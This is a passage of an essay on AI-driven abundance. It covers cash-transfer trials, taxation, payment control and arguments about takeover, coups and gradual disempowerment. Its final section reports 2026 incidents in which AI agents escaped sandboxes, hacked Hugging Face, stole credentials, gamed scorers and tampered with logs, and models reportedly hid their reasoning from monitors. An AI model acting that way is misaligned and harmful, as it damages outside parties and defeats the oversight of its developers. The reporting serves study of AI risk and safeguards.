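OpenResearch, a non-profit research group that Altman helped to fund, ran the largest recent American trial. It recruited 3,000 adults aged 21 to 40 with low or moderate incomes in Texas and Illinois. From late 2020, 1,000 of them, chosen at random, received $1,000 a month for three years, while the rest received $50 a month. Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues (2024), in *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income*, found that the larger payment reduced employment by about 2 percentage points and working time by 1.3 to 1.4 hours a week. Excluding the payments, recipients' income fell by about $1,500 a year, or 12 cents for each dollar they received. They used the extra free time mostly for leisure and did not find better jobs. They spent more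 on food, rent and transport. Their stress and mental health improved at first, but these improvements faded after the first year.

Reason's main objection to universal payments is that people work less when they get money for nothing. Participants in the trial did work less, but the drop was modest even though the payment was large compared with what they earned. The drop also matters only while the economy needs their work.

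In Kenya, the charity GiveDirectly is running a much longer trial in 295 villages. In 44 villages, every adult receives about 75 cents a day for twelve years. In 80 others, the payments lasted two years, and in 71, each adult got about $500 at once, roughly the value of the two-year payments. The remaining 100 villages received nothing. *Universal Basic Income* (Banerjee, Faye and colleagues, 2023) reported results after about two years. People did not work less overall, but many moved from wage work to their own businesses. Those with a twelve-year promise or a lump sum started more businesses than those with two years of payments. The two-year and twelve-year groups had received the same amount by then, so the difference between them came from what they expected to receive later.

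Alaska has paid a yearly dividend to residents across the state since 1982, with no end date. *The Labor Market Impacts of Universal and Permanent Cash Transfers* (Damon Jones and Ioana Marinescu, 2022) compared Alaska with a weighted mix of other states that had followed similar trends before the dividend began. The dividend had no measurable effect on the share of people in work, though part-time work rose by 1.8 percentage points. Employment probably held up partly because residents spent the money locally, which created jobs. However, the dividend was never large enough to live on.

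None of these studies tests a society without paid work. Participants and their neighbours could take a job whenever they liked, and the money came from taxpayers, donors or oil, in economies that ran on human labour. The trials are good evidence that poor people spend cash sensibly and don't stop working in large numbers, but they can't show whether people would live well if nobody could earn a wage, or whether those who controlled production would keep paying.

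### Who would pay the taxes

Governments in rich countries now raise most of their money by taxing wages. Korinek and Lockwood, in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, warn that this revenue may shrink just when the need for redistribution is greatest.

Trammell and Patel propose a progressive tax on capital, which would have to be worldwide. Today a factory needs skilled workers nearby, which ties it to certain countries. A robot factory could go almost anywhere, and in an economy where capital doubled every year, investors could leave a country within a year or so by building all their new machines elsewhere. Governments have a mixed record of coordinating on taxes. More than 130 countries agreed in 2021 on a minimum tax for large multinationals, but in 2025 the G7 governments agreed to exempt American companies from its main parts.

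Albrecht objects that a capital tax would hurt workers even if every country levied it. If savers insist on a 5 per cent return after tax, a 50 per cent tax means a machine must earn 10 per cent before anyone will build it. Companies therefore build fewer machines, and workers with less equipment earn less. This is a serious objection during the transition. Once nobody earns a wage, the tax would slow growth instead. In the machine-only economy that grew by 15 per cent a year, taxing a fifth of output and giving it to people who spent all of it would cut growth to 11 per cent.

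A consumption tax does less damage because it does not tax savings. Tabarrok favours moving taxes from wages to consumption, which would compensate workers without raising total revenue. But a family that reinvests almost everything would pay little and keep accumulating wealth, so Trammell and Patel prefer to tax capital.

A tax on land avoids both problems, since nobody can move land abroad or stop producing it. But natural resources earn only about 5 per cent of world income, so that is the most the tax could raise. It would nearly cover the 5.3 per cent transfer in Tabarrok's extreme case, but less than a fifth of the 28 per cent needed when there is no paid work. Scarcity rents might grow as other goods became cheap, and a land tax would then raise more.

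### Who controls the payment, and who could stop it

In *Economic Policy for AGI*, published by the DeepMind Institute, a platform that Google researchers set up to publish essays in their own names, Jacobs and Imas (2026) evaluate eleven policies. They assess whether each policy gives people agency and democratic power, protects their welfare, and would hold up across different AI scenarios, and whether governments could carry it out. Debates about universal income mostly concern welfare. Agency, democratic power and resilience across scenarios matter just as much here, because the weak sense of post-scarcity requires that people have the necessities *reliably*.

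Trammell and Ho (2026), in *Controlling the capital after AGI*, compare the main proposals by how much control over capital each gives to citizens.

| Proposal | Who controls the payment | What could end it |
|---|---|---|
| Universal basic or high income | The government | An ordinary budget vote |
| State investment fund | The government, as shareholder | A vote to spend the income on something else |
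| Universal basic capital | Each citizen, as shareholder | Sale by the owner, or confiscation |
| Company profit-sharing pledge | The company, under a contract | Weak enforcement, or profits moved elsewhere |
| Transfers between countries | Foreign governments | A vote in which recipients have no say |

A universal basic income is a regular cash payment to everyone. In April 2026, Musk proposed a larger version, a "universal HIGH INCOME" paid by federal government cheque. Even if machine-made goods became cheaper, as he expects, people with bigger cheques would still bid against each other for well-placed land. The payment also needs a rule for its size, and *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) recommends linking it to something like total output. If a payment that started at 10 per cent of GDP rose only with prices, it would be worth 1.5 per cent of GDP after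 twenty years of 10 per cent annual growth.

A Google DeepMind research paper, also called *Economic Policy for AGI*, assesses 24 policies with an automated, multi-agent method and favours a negative income tax. Under such a tax, a person with no income might receive $12,000 a year and lose 50 cents of it for each dollar earned, so the payment would end at $24,000 in earnings. This suits an uncertain transition because it costs little while most people have jobs and becomes a basic income if they lose them. However, it would not prevent a later government from cutting or ending the payment.

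Many advocates of shared ownership think any state payment would be too insecure once the state no longer needs its citizens' work. Trammell and Ho think this may be too fatalistic, since every developed country already supports elderly and disabled people whose labour it doesn't need. But pensioners vote, and most workers expect to become pensioners. In a fully automated economy, voting would protect people's payments only as long as elections still decided who governed.

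A state fund gives somewhat more security, because its shares pay wherever the companies move, but the government can still cut what residents receive. Alaska's constitution protects its fund's capital but not the dividend. In 2016 the governor cut the payment by about half, and the state's supreme court upheld the cut the following year. The legislature now sets the amount annually. In 2025 it was $1,000, when the fund was worth more than $100,000 per resident.

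Universal basic capital would give each person shares of their own. Berggruen and Gardels, in *Universal Basic Capital*, present it as a replacement for wages as the way people share in prosperity. A government would find it harder to take shares from millions of owners than to trim a budget, but the owners could still lose their shares by selling them. In the early 1990s Russia gave every citizen a voucher to exchange for shares in state companies. Many people sold theirs for very little, and a small group soon controlled the most valuable firms. A ban on selling would prevent this, but it would give people less control over what they owned. Trammell and Ho also consider an extreme version in which citizens could physically switch off some of the machines, much as workers can now strike. They offer it mainly to illustrate the principle, and note the risks of building off-switches into critical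 infrastructure.

AI companies have published their own plans, including public wealth funds. In an extract in The Volokh Conspiracy's *The Politics of Jobless Prosperity* (2026), the political scientist Andy Hall doubts that companies can settle the terms in advance, because people have usually had to force such bargains on the powerful. If he is right, people should secure a claim on the machines' income while workers can still withhold something owners need.

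### Sharing between countries

Most people live in countries that own very little of the AI industry. Trammell and Patel expect full automation to slow or end poor countries' catch-up growth, because cheap labour would no longer attract investment. Each country's income would then depend mostly on the capital it started with. Mineral wealth would help only a few countries, and foreign companies own much of it.

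One proposal is the Windfall Clause, which Jang's *A free market solution to AI benefit sharing* describes as a commitment by AI firms to donate a large share of any extraordinary profits. Signing today would cost a company nothing unless its profits became enormous, but by then it might also be powerful enough to ignore the commitment.

If the world economy grew tenfold, paying $3 a day to everyone now in extreme poverty would take only about 0.05 per cent of output. But rich countries' aid in 2024 was less than half the target that the United Nations set in 1970, at 0.33 per cent of their national income. In 2025 the United States dismantled its main aid agency within months, and the people who had relied on it had no vote on the decision.

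## Arguments about mistakes that could lose the chance for good

The irreversibility claim concerns mistakes that no later government or generation could correct. These would be worse than the 2025 cuts to American foreign aid, which a later government could reverse, although it could not bring back anyone who died in the meantime. Nobody has observed an irreversible mistake of this kind, so the case rests on arguments about how one could happen. Anyone who makes such an argument has to explain why the loss would be permanent.

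### Four classes of existential catastrophe

In his 2013 paper, Nick Bostrom divided existential catastrophes into four classes based on what he calls technological maturity, the point at which people's productivity and control over nature are close to the highest possible. Humanity could die out before reaching it, survive without ever reaching it, reach it in a badly and permanently flawed form, or reach it in good shape and later ruin its prospects.

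| Class | Example from the AI transition | What would make it permanent |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction | An AI system with the wrong goal kills everyone | Nobody is left to try again |
| Permanent stagnation | A world government bans advanced AI for good | Surveillance catches every attempt to lift the ban |
| Flawed realisation | A small group takes over the automated economy and excludes everyone else | Machine soldiers and police never refuse its orders |
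| Later ruin | A rich, free society lets anyone make AI-designed weapons | The weapons kill everyone, or keep destroying whatever survivors rebuild |

AI could lead to later ruin even if it always obeyed people. Nielsen (2024), in *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, asks whether people will ever discover a "recipe for ruin", a cheap and simple procedure that a small group with ordinary education and resources could use to do catastrophic damage to humanity. Nobody knows of one today. He thinks such recipes probably exist and that superhuman AI would help people find them sooner, though he offers this as an opinion, not a proof.

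Whether a recipe is disastrous also depends on the defences against it. A virus that would devastate one population may do little harm to another that is already immune. The worst case is a recipe that no defence can stop, because the only protection would then be to suppress the research that leads to it. Abundance would add to the danger because far more people could afford a laboratory.

### Building systems that nobody can correct

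The best-known argument that AI could cause human extinction comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who lead the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they claim that superhuman AI built with anything like present methods would kill everyone. MIRI reports that its research leaders put the chance of extinction above 90 per cent unless governments intervene aggressively and soon.

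The philosopher Leonard Dung sets out a similar case more formally. Dung, in *The argument for near-term human disempowerment through AI*, argues for permanent disempowerment by 2100 from four premises:

1. It will be possible to build AI that could overpower humanity.
2. Someone will build it, because the rewards are large and it is hard to get everyone to hold back.
3. Aligning such AI is a hard technical problem, so some of these systems will have goals their designers did not intend.
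4. Taking power from people is useful for a wide range of goals, so such systems will try to do it.

Yudkowsky and Soares support the third premise by describing AI models as "grown, not crafted", a phrase that a review in Lawfare quotes. Engineers run a training process that adjusts billions of numbers until the model's output scores well. They do not write the model's goals into it, and many different goals could produce the same good scores. The book compares this to evolution, which gave people a taste for sugar because sugar contains energy. People then invented sweeteners that have the taste without the energy.

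MIRI's *The problem* (2025) adds that most of the goals a superhuman system could have would be very bad for people. This is weak support by itself, because developers do not choose goals at random, and training strongly favours systems that behave well in the situations developers test. The worry is how a system would behave in situations they cannot test, above all one in which it could take control and get away with it.

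Yudkowsky and Soares expect that people could solve alignment with enough attempts. But Adler's review of their book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, explains why it might be "one-strike-and-you're-out". If an AI system takes control, nobody can switch it off and build a better one, so the loss would be permanent. Developers can practise only on systems too weak to take over, and the first one strong enough to do so has to work.

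Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two Princeton computer scientists, had already made the main counter-argument in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They argue that a capable system has only the power people give it, and that businesses will not trust it with important decisions until it has proved reliable at minor ones. A system that badly misunderstood its instructions would fail at the minor ones. They say ordinary precautions, such as limiting what a system can access and monitoring what it does, also work when its goals are wrong.

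The usual reply is that a system clever enough to be dangerous might also recognise a test and behave well until it had more power. Narayanan and Kapoor consider this kind of deception an engineering problem. Which side is right depends largely on timing. If AI systems cause serious but limited harm for years before any system could take over, developers will have many chances to learn from failure. But if AI research speeds itself up, those years could shrink to months. Businesses may also hand over power to AI systems faster than Narayanan and Kapoor expect. Qureshi (2026) points out in *How AI could create the world's biggest problems*, an article for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, that AI systems could more easily gather the resources to overpower people if they already had crucial roles in the economy.

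Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) raise a different objection, that the case lacks evidence and the book relies on parables and analogies. They run Mechanize, a company that aims to automate work, so they have an interest in the answer, but the criticism is fair. Nielsen gives one reason the evidence may be hard to supply: if a person can describe a route to catastrophe in detail, finding it did not take superhuman intelligence. That may explain why the evidence is missing, but it does not justify 90 per cent confidence.

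Dung's argument is strongest where it shares assumptions with the hopes for abundance. AI that could end scarcity would have to run mines, power stations and factories without human help, so it would not need to keep people alive for their labour. Anyone who believes that advanced AI could end scarcity therefore accepts much of Dung's first premise. The remaining disagreement is mainly about the AI's goals and whether people could control it.

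### Letting a small group seize power

Nielsen argues that solving alignment would not remove the danger, because a dictator or a doomsday cult could still use an obedient system to do enormous damage.

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-enabled coups*, develop the argument about dictators. Coups fail when enough soldiers, officials and engineers refuse to cooperate, but advanced AI could do all their jobs. A few people are likely to control the most capable systems at first, and they could take over a state without persuading anyone else to help.

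They describe three ways this could happen. A head of government could replace officials and soldiers with AI systems that are loyal to him personally. Someone inside an AI company could give its models a secret loyalty that would remain when governments and armies started using them. Or a company's leaders could keep the best systems for themselves and use them to plan strategy, find weaknesses in other people's computers and design weapons.

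The main reason to think that such a loss would be temporary is that dictatorships have always ended or changed eventually. Communist rule in Russia lasted 74 years. Dictators die, their heirs quarrel, their armies mutiny, and foreign powers defeat them. AI could weaken each of these checks. Machine soldiers would not mutiny, medicine might keep a ruler alive much longer, and an AI system could carry out his instructions indefinitely after his death.

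Foreign competition is harder to remove. A regime that controlled one country would still face others with advanced AI of their own, and it might fall behind if it governed badly. For the loss to be permanent, the regime would have to dominate the world or reach a stable agreement with the other powers. World domination would require a very large lead, but an economy that doubled every year could quickly turn a small lead into a large one.

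A dictator who seized power would not necessarily keep people poor, but they could not rely on having necessities, because he could change his mind and nobody could stop him.

### Losing influence gradually

People could also lose control without anyone seizing it. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that this could happen even if AI improved slowly and no system ever tried to gain power. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

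1. Economies, states and cultures mostly give people what they want, but nothing guarantees that they will continue to.
2. People keep them on course partly through deliberate acts, such as voting and choosing what to buy, and partly because institutions cannot run without human work and thought.
3. As AI takes over that work, institutions will depend less on people, and both kinds of influence will weaken.
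4. Where institutions already reward harmful behaviour, AI will pursue those rewards more effectively than people do.
5. A loss of influence in one area will spread to others, for example when companies use their growing wealth to shape laws and public opinion.
6. People will therefore become unable to command resources or affect what happens to them.

The idea about states extends the comparison with oil-rich governments that do not need their citizens' taxes. Kulveit and colleagues apply the same idea to every large institution at once. A company that insists on human decisions will lose business to one that does not, and a country that relies on human soldiers and officials will lose ground to its rivals, so each has a reason to replace people with AI.

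They distinguish two outcomes. In the milder one, people become richer through shares or state payments while their relative influence shrinks towards nothing. This could count as weak post-scarcity, at least for a while. In the harsher one, AI-run businesses outbid people for land, energy and raw materials, and people struggle to buy necessities even though the economy looks rich on paper.

People have recovered from slavery, famine and totalitarian rule, which gives some reason to doubt that this loss would be permanent. Kulveit and colleagues answer that even the worst regimes needed people, so those people had some influence, and systems that failed to meet their basic needs collapsed. An economy that ran without people could keep going even if those needs went unmet. The loss would be easy to reverse while people could still strike, vote out a government or rebel, but at some point after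 that it would become permanent, perhaps without anyone noticing when.

Tom Davidson, one of the researchers who studied coups, doubts that everyone would lose out this way. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, which he describes as very rough notes, he points out that if AI systems do all the work but own nothing, the income goes to the people who own them. Those owners would also have truthful AI advisers to warn them that they were losing control. He therefore expects power to concentrate among a few people. He guesses that all humans losing out despite good alignment is about a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. He also argues that people could use AI to help them deal with a gradual problem as it emerged.

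Owning something on paper does not always mean controlling it, however. British taxes are still collected in the king's name, but he has no say in the rates or the spending. Shareholders in an AI-run economy could end up in a similar position. But British kings lost their power through civil war and revolution as well as slow custom, so their history does not show that powerful people lose control without noticing.

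Early warning also doesn't guarantee action. Scientists have warned about climate change for decades, and governments have responded slowly because each country gains from cheap fuel while everyone shares the damage. Davidson would reply that only a few countries and companies lead in AI, so fewer people have to agree.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that gradual scenarios also assume technological progress continues uninterrupted while people lose influence. But if mass unemployment led to unrest or a financial crash, investment in AI could fall sharply, slowing progress and giving people time to respond.

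Estimates of the risk differ widely. Kulveit and colleagues quote the AI researcher Andrew Critch, who gives a 50 per cent chance that people will gradually cede control in a way that leads to extinction. Neither his figure nor Davidson's comes from data. The evidence supports the narrower claim that people whose work nobody needs have less bargaining power. Gradual disempowerment seems more convincing as an account of how most people could lose influence to a few than of how everyone could lose it to machines.

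### War and reckless competition

The leaders of a country may expect that whoever builds advanced AI first will dominate everyone else. A simple game shows why this belief could lead both sides to take risks that neither wants. Suppose two countries are racing, and each values winning at 100, a win by its rival at 20, and a catastrophe at 0. A careful winner has a 2 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, and a hasty one has a 20 per cent chance. If both are careful or both rush, each is equally likely to win, but if only one rushes, it always wins. The table shows the average result for one country.

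| | Rival is careful | Rival rushes |
|---|---|---|
| Country is careful | 59 | 16 |
| Country rushes | 80 | 48 |

Each country does better by rushing, whatever its rival does. Both therefore rush, and each gets 48 when it could have had 59. The chance of catastrophe is ten times higher than if both had been careful.

Now suppose each country values its rival's win at 80, perhaps because they have agreed to share the benefits. If the rival is careful, a country gets 88 by being careful and 80 by rushing. If the rival rushes, it gets 64 by being careful and 72 by rushing. Inspections could now solve the problem, because each country would be careful if it knew that the other was. In the original game, the countries would also need penalties for rushing. Whether inspections are enough therefore depends on how badly each country expects to fare if it loses.

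MIRI (2024) argues that humanity can survive only if it stops treating AI as a field for international rivalry. That rivalry could also start a war before anyone finishes the race, because a country that expected its rival to gain permanent dominance within a year might attack the rival's data centres now, even at the risk of retaliation. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, argues that the threat of such sabotage could deter countries from trying to dominate. Deterrence could work, provided each side can see what the other is doing and judges it correctly.

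Humanity would probably recover from a war unless it killed nearly everyone. In *The Precipice*, Toby Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe from nuclear war within a century at about one in a thousand, far below his one in ten for misaligned AI. Survivors could learn from books and salvage refined metal from the ruins. Easily reached oil would be scarcer than it was for the first industrial societies, which might slow recovery, but survivors would still have sunlight and wind. War is more likely to cause permanent loss indirectly, by leading to hasty AI development, new biological weapons or a single victor with no rivals.

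### Fixing values or property too early

A permanent settlement could be a mistake even if everyone agreed to it at the time. If the governments of 1800 had been able to make their laws unchangeable, slavery would still be legal in much of the world and almost no women could vote. People today may be making moral errors that their descendants would recognise, perhaps about animals or AI systems.

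Past attempts to make political arrangements permanent failed because people forgot, reinterpreted or resisted them. Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argued in *AGI and Lock-in* (2022) that advanced AI could remove those causes. An AI system could preserve a detailed record of its founders' values and apply them consistently for millions of years. Copies stored in many places could correct one another's errors. Only an outside force, such as a stronger rival, could then end the arrangement.

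Ownership of space is the clearest case in which an early rule could have lasting effects. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 bars countries from claiming the Moon or other celestial bodies as their territory, but a 2015 American law allows citizens to own what they extract there. Suppose the rule becomes first come, first served, and two companies send out robots whose holdings double every year. By the time nothing was left to claim, the company that started first would own two-thirds of everything if it had a one-year lead, and 99.9 per cent if it had a ten-year lead.

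In 1494 Spain and Portugal divided the lands outside Europe between them in the Treaty of Tordesillas. England, France and the Netherlands ignored it as soon as they had enough ships, so a claim on paper may not last. A claim to space might last longer if machines already occupied and defended the territory, because an attacker would have to cross enormous distances. But such a claim would not prevent weak post-scarcity, since the Earth receives far more sunlight than ten billion people would need to live comfortably. The claim would matter to people on Earth mainly if the owners used their wealth to dominate everyone else.

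Leaving everything open also has a downside. In *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?*, Hanson suggests that much of the fear of AI's strange values would apply equally to our distant descendants, because culture will change their values too. If any large change in values counts as a catastrophe, only lock-in can prevent one. A more reasonable aim is to let values change through argument and experience, while preventing any one group from ending the process. Temporary rules could help, such as a treaty on space resources that expires after thirty years unless countries renew it.

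### Never building advanced AI

Never building advanced AI would avoid all these dangers, but it could itself be a permanent loss. Suppose that with advanced AI, people could settle other star systems and support a million times as many good lives as the Earth can. If they never build it and stay on Earth, they lose 99.9999 per cent of that potential. Extinction would lose 100 per cent, so on this way of counting, a permanent ban is almost as bad.

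The calculation gives possible future people the same weight as people alive now. Extinction would kill more than eight billion people, while a ban would leave them alive, although some would die of diseases that AI might have cured. Anyone who thinks an outcome is bad mainly because it harms particular people will consider extinction far worse than a ban.

The comparison also assumes that only advanced AI could take people to the stars, or even make them comfortable on Earth. Ordinary economic growth could still end scarcity of necessities, though it might never shorten the working week to one morning. A ban could also preserve some of AI's benefits by exempting narrower systems that design medicines or run power grids.

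The weakest part of the case is the claim that the loss would be permanent. Any later generation could lift a ban or stop enforcing it, and they would probably have plenty of time to do so. Ord put the chance that natural disasters such as asteroids and supervolcanoes will end humanity at about one in 10,000 per century. From those disasters alone, humanity would have an even chance of surviving for nearly 700,000 years. Human-made dangers are much greater. Ord thought AI was the largest of them, but a ban on AI would still leave the dangers of engineered diseases and nuclear weapons.

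A ban on advanced AI would most plausibly become permanent through its enforcement. As computers became more powerful, a small group might eventually be able to train a dangerous system with ordinary equipment, and a government could prevent that only by watching almost everyone. A state with that much information about its citizens could also stop them from campaigning to change the law. By contrast, a ban that voters could repeal would only delay the technology, even if it lasted for centuries.

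### When preventing one mistake makes another more likely

MIRI's *Briefing on Extinction-Level AI Threats* proposes that governments build an "off-switch", meaning the systems needed to restrict AI development worldwide. Governments would track the relevant hardware and allow advanced work only at a limited number of monitored and secured sites. This would slow the race and make it easier to stop a dangerous project. But whoever ran those sites would have the only advanced AI in the world, which is close to the exclusive access that Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar fear. Several governments could share control so that none could use the AI alone, but then any one of them might be able to block an urgent shutdown.

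If thousands of organisations have advanced AI, none of them can easily dominate the rest, but each one adds to the chance that someone will find a recipe for ruin or build a system that nobody can control.

Developers face a similar choice about how obedient to make AI systems. A system that follows every order is easier to correct but also easier to use in a coup. One that refuses illegal orders could protect a constitution, but it might also refuse a legitimate shutdown if it misread the law. Developers could try to avoid both problems by training systems to decline harmful tasks but never resist correction, though this would not help if the people planning the coup could retrain the system.

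A coup could also lead to loss of control over AI. A commenter on *AI-enabled coups* points out that anyone who used AI to seize power would have to trust it with that power, and could not easily use other people to check it. If the system had goals of its own, it could keep the power for itself.

State payments protect people from poverty, but Kulveit and colleagues warn that the payments also make people depend on the state just as their influence over it weakens. They see a similar difficulty in limits on AI that only some countries adopt, because the most powerful economies could then be those where people have the least say.

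A pause can fail in much the same way. If the most careful developers have a one-year lead and stop alone for eighteen months, less careful ones will be about six months ahead when the pause ends. A pause that stops companies from training new models but not from buying chips could also lead to a sudden jump in progress once training resumes. At the recent growth rate of 2.6-fold a year, developers would have almost seven times as much computing capacity after two years. Progress that might have taken those two years could then happen within months, leaving less time to notice mistakes than if nobody had paused.

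A better pause would cover every leading country, limit chips as well as training, and set out in advance what researchers must show before work resumes. But this would need international inspectors with access to every large data centre, and governments would have to decide who controls the inspectors.

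## Incidents and safety tests: whether developers are avoiding those mistakes

No international inspectors monitor AI development, so for now the companies building the most capable systems mostly oversee their own work. In 2026, several of their systems did harmful things that nobody had asked for. None of these incidents came close to an existential catastrophe, but they are the best evidence on whether the early steps towards one, such as systems escaping their developers' control, happen in practice.

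### The break-in at Hugging Face

The best-documented incident began in July, when OpenAI used a set of 898 exercises called ExploitGym to measure how well some of its models could attack software. Each agent worked in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer that should have kept it off the internet and away from other agents. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how the agents got around these restrictions and communicated through an improvised message board. They then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for help with the exercises.

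They ran their own code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, took full control of one, and obtained some private data and credentials for the company's messaging system. They also copied private test data into a public dataset. A few days later, agents gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters. OpenAI says the events did not affect its customers' data or its products. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that the agents also hacked four other services. OpenAI says one agent took control of part of a customer's application on Modal, a cloud platform for AI.

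OpenAI could have stopped this earlier. One of its teams saw agents using a message board and reaching the internet in late May, but the staff who dealt with an outage in early July did not know how significant that was. They rebuilt the affected system, which unintentionally wiped the board, and restarted the tests. The agents had a new board by 8 July. Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July, three days before OpenAI's own alarm went off. Willison (2026) notes in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that Hugging Face had already cancelled the stolen credentials when OpenAI asked it to.

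### Why the agents kept going

OpenAI attributes the behaviour partly to training that had rewarded some kinds of cheating, and partly to exercises that may have had no solution. Its models had never solved 198 of the 898 exercises (22 per cent), and those 198 made up 93 per cent of the exercises that agents discussed on the board. Earlier models usually stopped when they met a restriction, but OpenAI had reported in July that one new model often kept trying, including by looking for ways to act outside its sandbox.

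Most of the agents had already got the right answers by cheating. But some had read the public version of the scoring program and concluded that an answer would not count without a proper solution. OpenAI's version did not check for one, so days of further hacking could not have improved their scores.

OpenAI also let outsiders investigate. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes a six-day investigation at the company's offices for Redwood Research and METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities. Greenblatt writes in a summary that the agents took less than four hours to find a cheat that worked on every exercise, then spent days trying to make the scorer accept it and tried to tamper with logs. About 1,200 agents used the board. noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging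 Face incident* adds that they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and that 700 of them took part in the attack.

OpenAI found that some agents stopped working on their own exercises and collected access and credentials because these might be useful to the group, though neither investigation describes a plan to take power from people. The agents' behavior is a small example of what Dung argues, that systems with ordinary goals will find power useful. It also fits Narayanan and Kapoor's view that such failures will show up while systems are still weak enough to stop.

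The agents' training against causing harm worked only some of the time. Some agents called the attack unethical in their written reasoning and refused to join. Another wrote that it should not harm outside systems, then carried on after a second agent posted "GO" and a six-minute deadline.

The investigation was only partly independent. OpenAI chose the period that the outside researchers examined, 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). That left out May and June, when the behaviour first appeared. The researchers say OpenAI redacted nothing important to their conclusions except where they note it, and noze reports that METR took no payment. A commenter on the LessWrong version, *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior*, wanted AI companies to give investigators the access and editorial freedom that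 American air-crash investigators have. That would be an improvement, because investigators could choose which weeks to examine.

### Other incidents, and what counting them can show

Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured tests dating back to April. Anadolu Agency reported that a malicious software package from one of the models had run on 15 systems. METR has documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*. Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* that by late September OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were investigating tens of thousands of security incidents. OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier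 AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

These totals are hard to interpret. An "incident" could be anything from an agent opening a forbidden web page to one stealing credentials, and the count rises when companies run more agents or search their records more carefully.

Controlled tests can at least measure how often a model misbehaves. In September the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, reported on an early version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with its cyber safeguards switched off. In 29.2 per cent of runs in a simulated environment, Astra successfully attacked targets outside its task without being asked to. The older GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3 per cent, according to The Next Web. The increase is worrying, but it may reflect skill as much as willingness, because a weaker model might attempt the same attack and fail.

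Neither kind of figure gives the probability of an existential catastrophe. Suppose investigators confirm 30,000 incidents, none of which did permanent harm. If every incident carried the same small, independent chance of catastrophe, this record would make a chance above about 1 in 10,000 unlikely. But at 1 in 10,000 each, another 30,000 incidents would have a 95 per cent chance of including at least one catastrophe. The assumption of equal chances is also doubtful, because later systems will be more capable. Such a record would therefore neither refute Yudkowsky and Soares, whose argument is about the first system strong enough to take over, nor support their estimate of over 90 per cent.

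### Evidence that safeguards work

Some of OpenAI's findings are encouraging. After the break-in, OpenAI built a test to measure how often a model compromises infrastructure while working on ExploitGym. The rate could fall more than 100-fold when the model ran with the instructions and control software that OpenAI uses in ChatGPT.

OpenAI also has automated monitors that read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it acts, but they were not running during the July tests. OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That estimate is probably optimistic, because an attack is easier to catch after studying it. Still, it suggests that ordinary precautions, which OpenAI had but didn't use, could have prevented the break-in. The technical problem therefore seems less worrying than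 the company's lack of care.

The company now requires this monitoring whenever models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools in training or testing. Staff should pause the activity if they can't confirm within 30 minutes that a serious alert is a false alarm. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that monitoring adds about 20 per cent to the cost of the computing it covers. A competitor could save that money by monitoring less.

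Monitors of this kind work only if a model's written reasoning reflects what it is doing. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn* describes a November Axios report, citing more than two dozen sources, that some unreleased models at the two companies had hidden their reasoning or given misleading explanations. Outsiders can't check these claims because the sources are anonymous and the models are unreleased. But OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote under his own name the same month that he expected the main methods of auditing alignment to degrade further.

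Developers also rate their own models. In its June system card for Claude Mythos 5, a document that sets out the model's abilities and risks, Anthropic concluded that without safeguards the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers, but that it had not crossed the company's threshold for novel chemical or biological weapons. In August OpenAI said that Astra might have reached "Critical", a threshold for cyber abilities in the company's main safety document, the Preparedness Framework. Unfavourable ratings are more believable than favourable ones, because a company gains little by exaggerating a danger that obliges it to restrict its own product. Even so, the companies write the thresholds themselves. OpenAI was already rewriting its framework when it announced the Astra finding, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

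### Pauses under competition

In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development whenever it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it did not have a significant lead over a competitor. The racing game predicts this, because a developer that is the only one being careful mostly helps its rivals.

Developers have nevertheless held back some work since the summer.

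| Period in 2026 | What the developer held back | Reason it gave |
|---|---|---|
| Summer, for two weeks | OpenAI: reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) on its latest models for release | To secure its research systems after the Hugging Face break-in |
| September, for 11 days | OpenAI: training of its most capable models | A research model had gained limited internet access |
| October | OpenAI: the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra | The model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope |
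| November, for at least six weeks | Anthropic: the first stage of training its next model | To protect the model from theft and improve its alignment |

The first two pauses were short, but OpenAI used the second to test its own research systems by having teams of agents attack them. The agents escaped from sandboxes and reached the internet. OpenAI says it fixed the weaknesses and found no route that agents could easily use without being detected by its monitors. It resumed training on 1 October without internet access. Later that month, METR and Redwood reported several new vulnerabilities, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents*.

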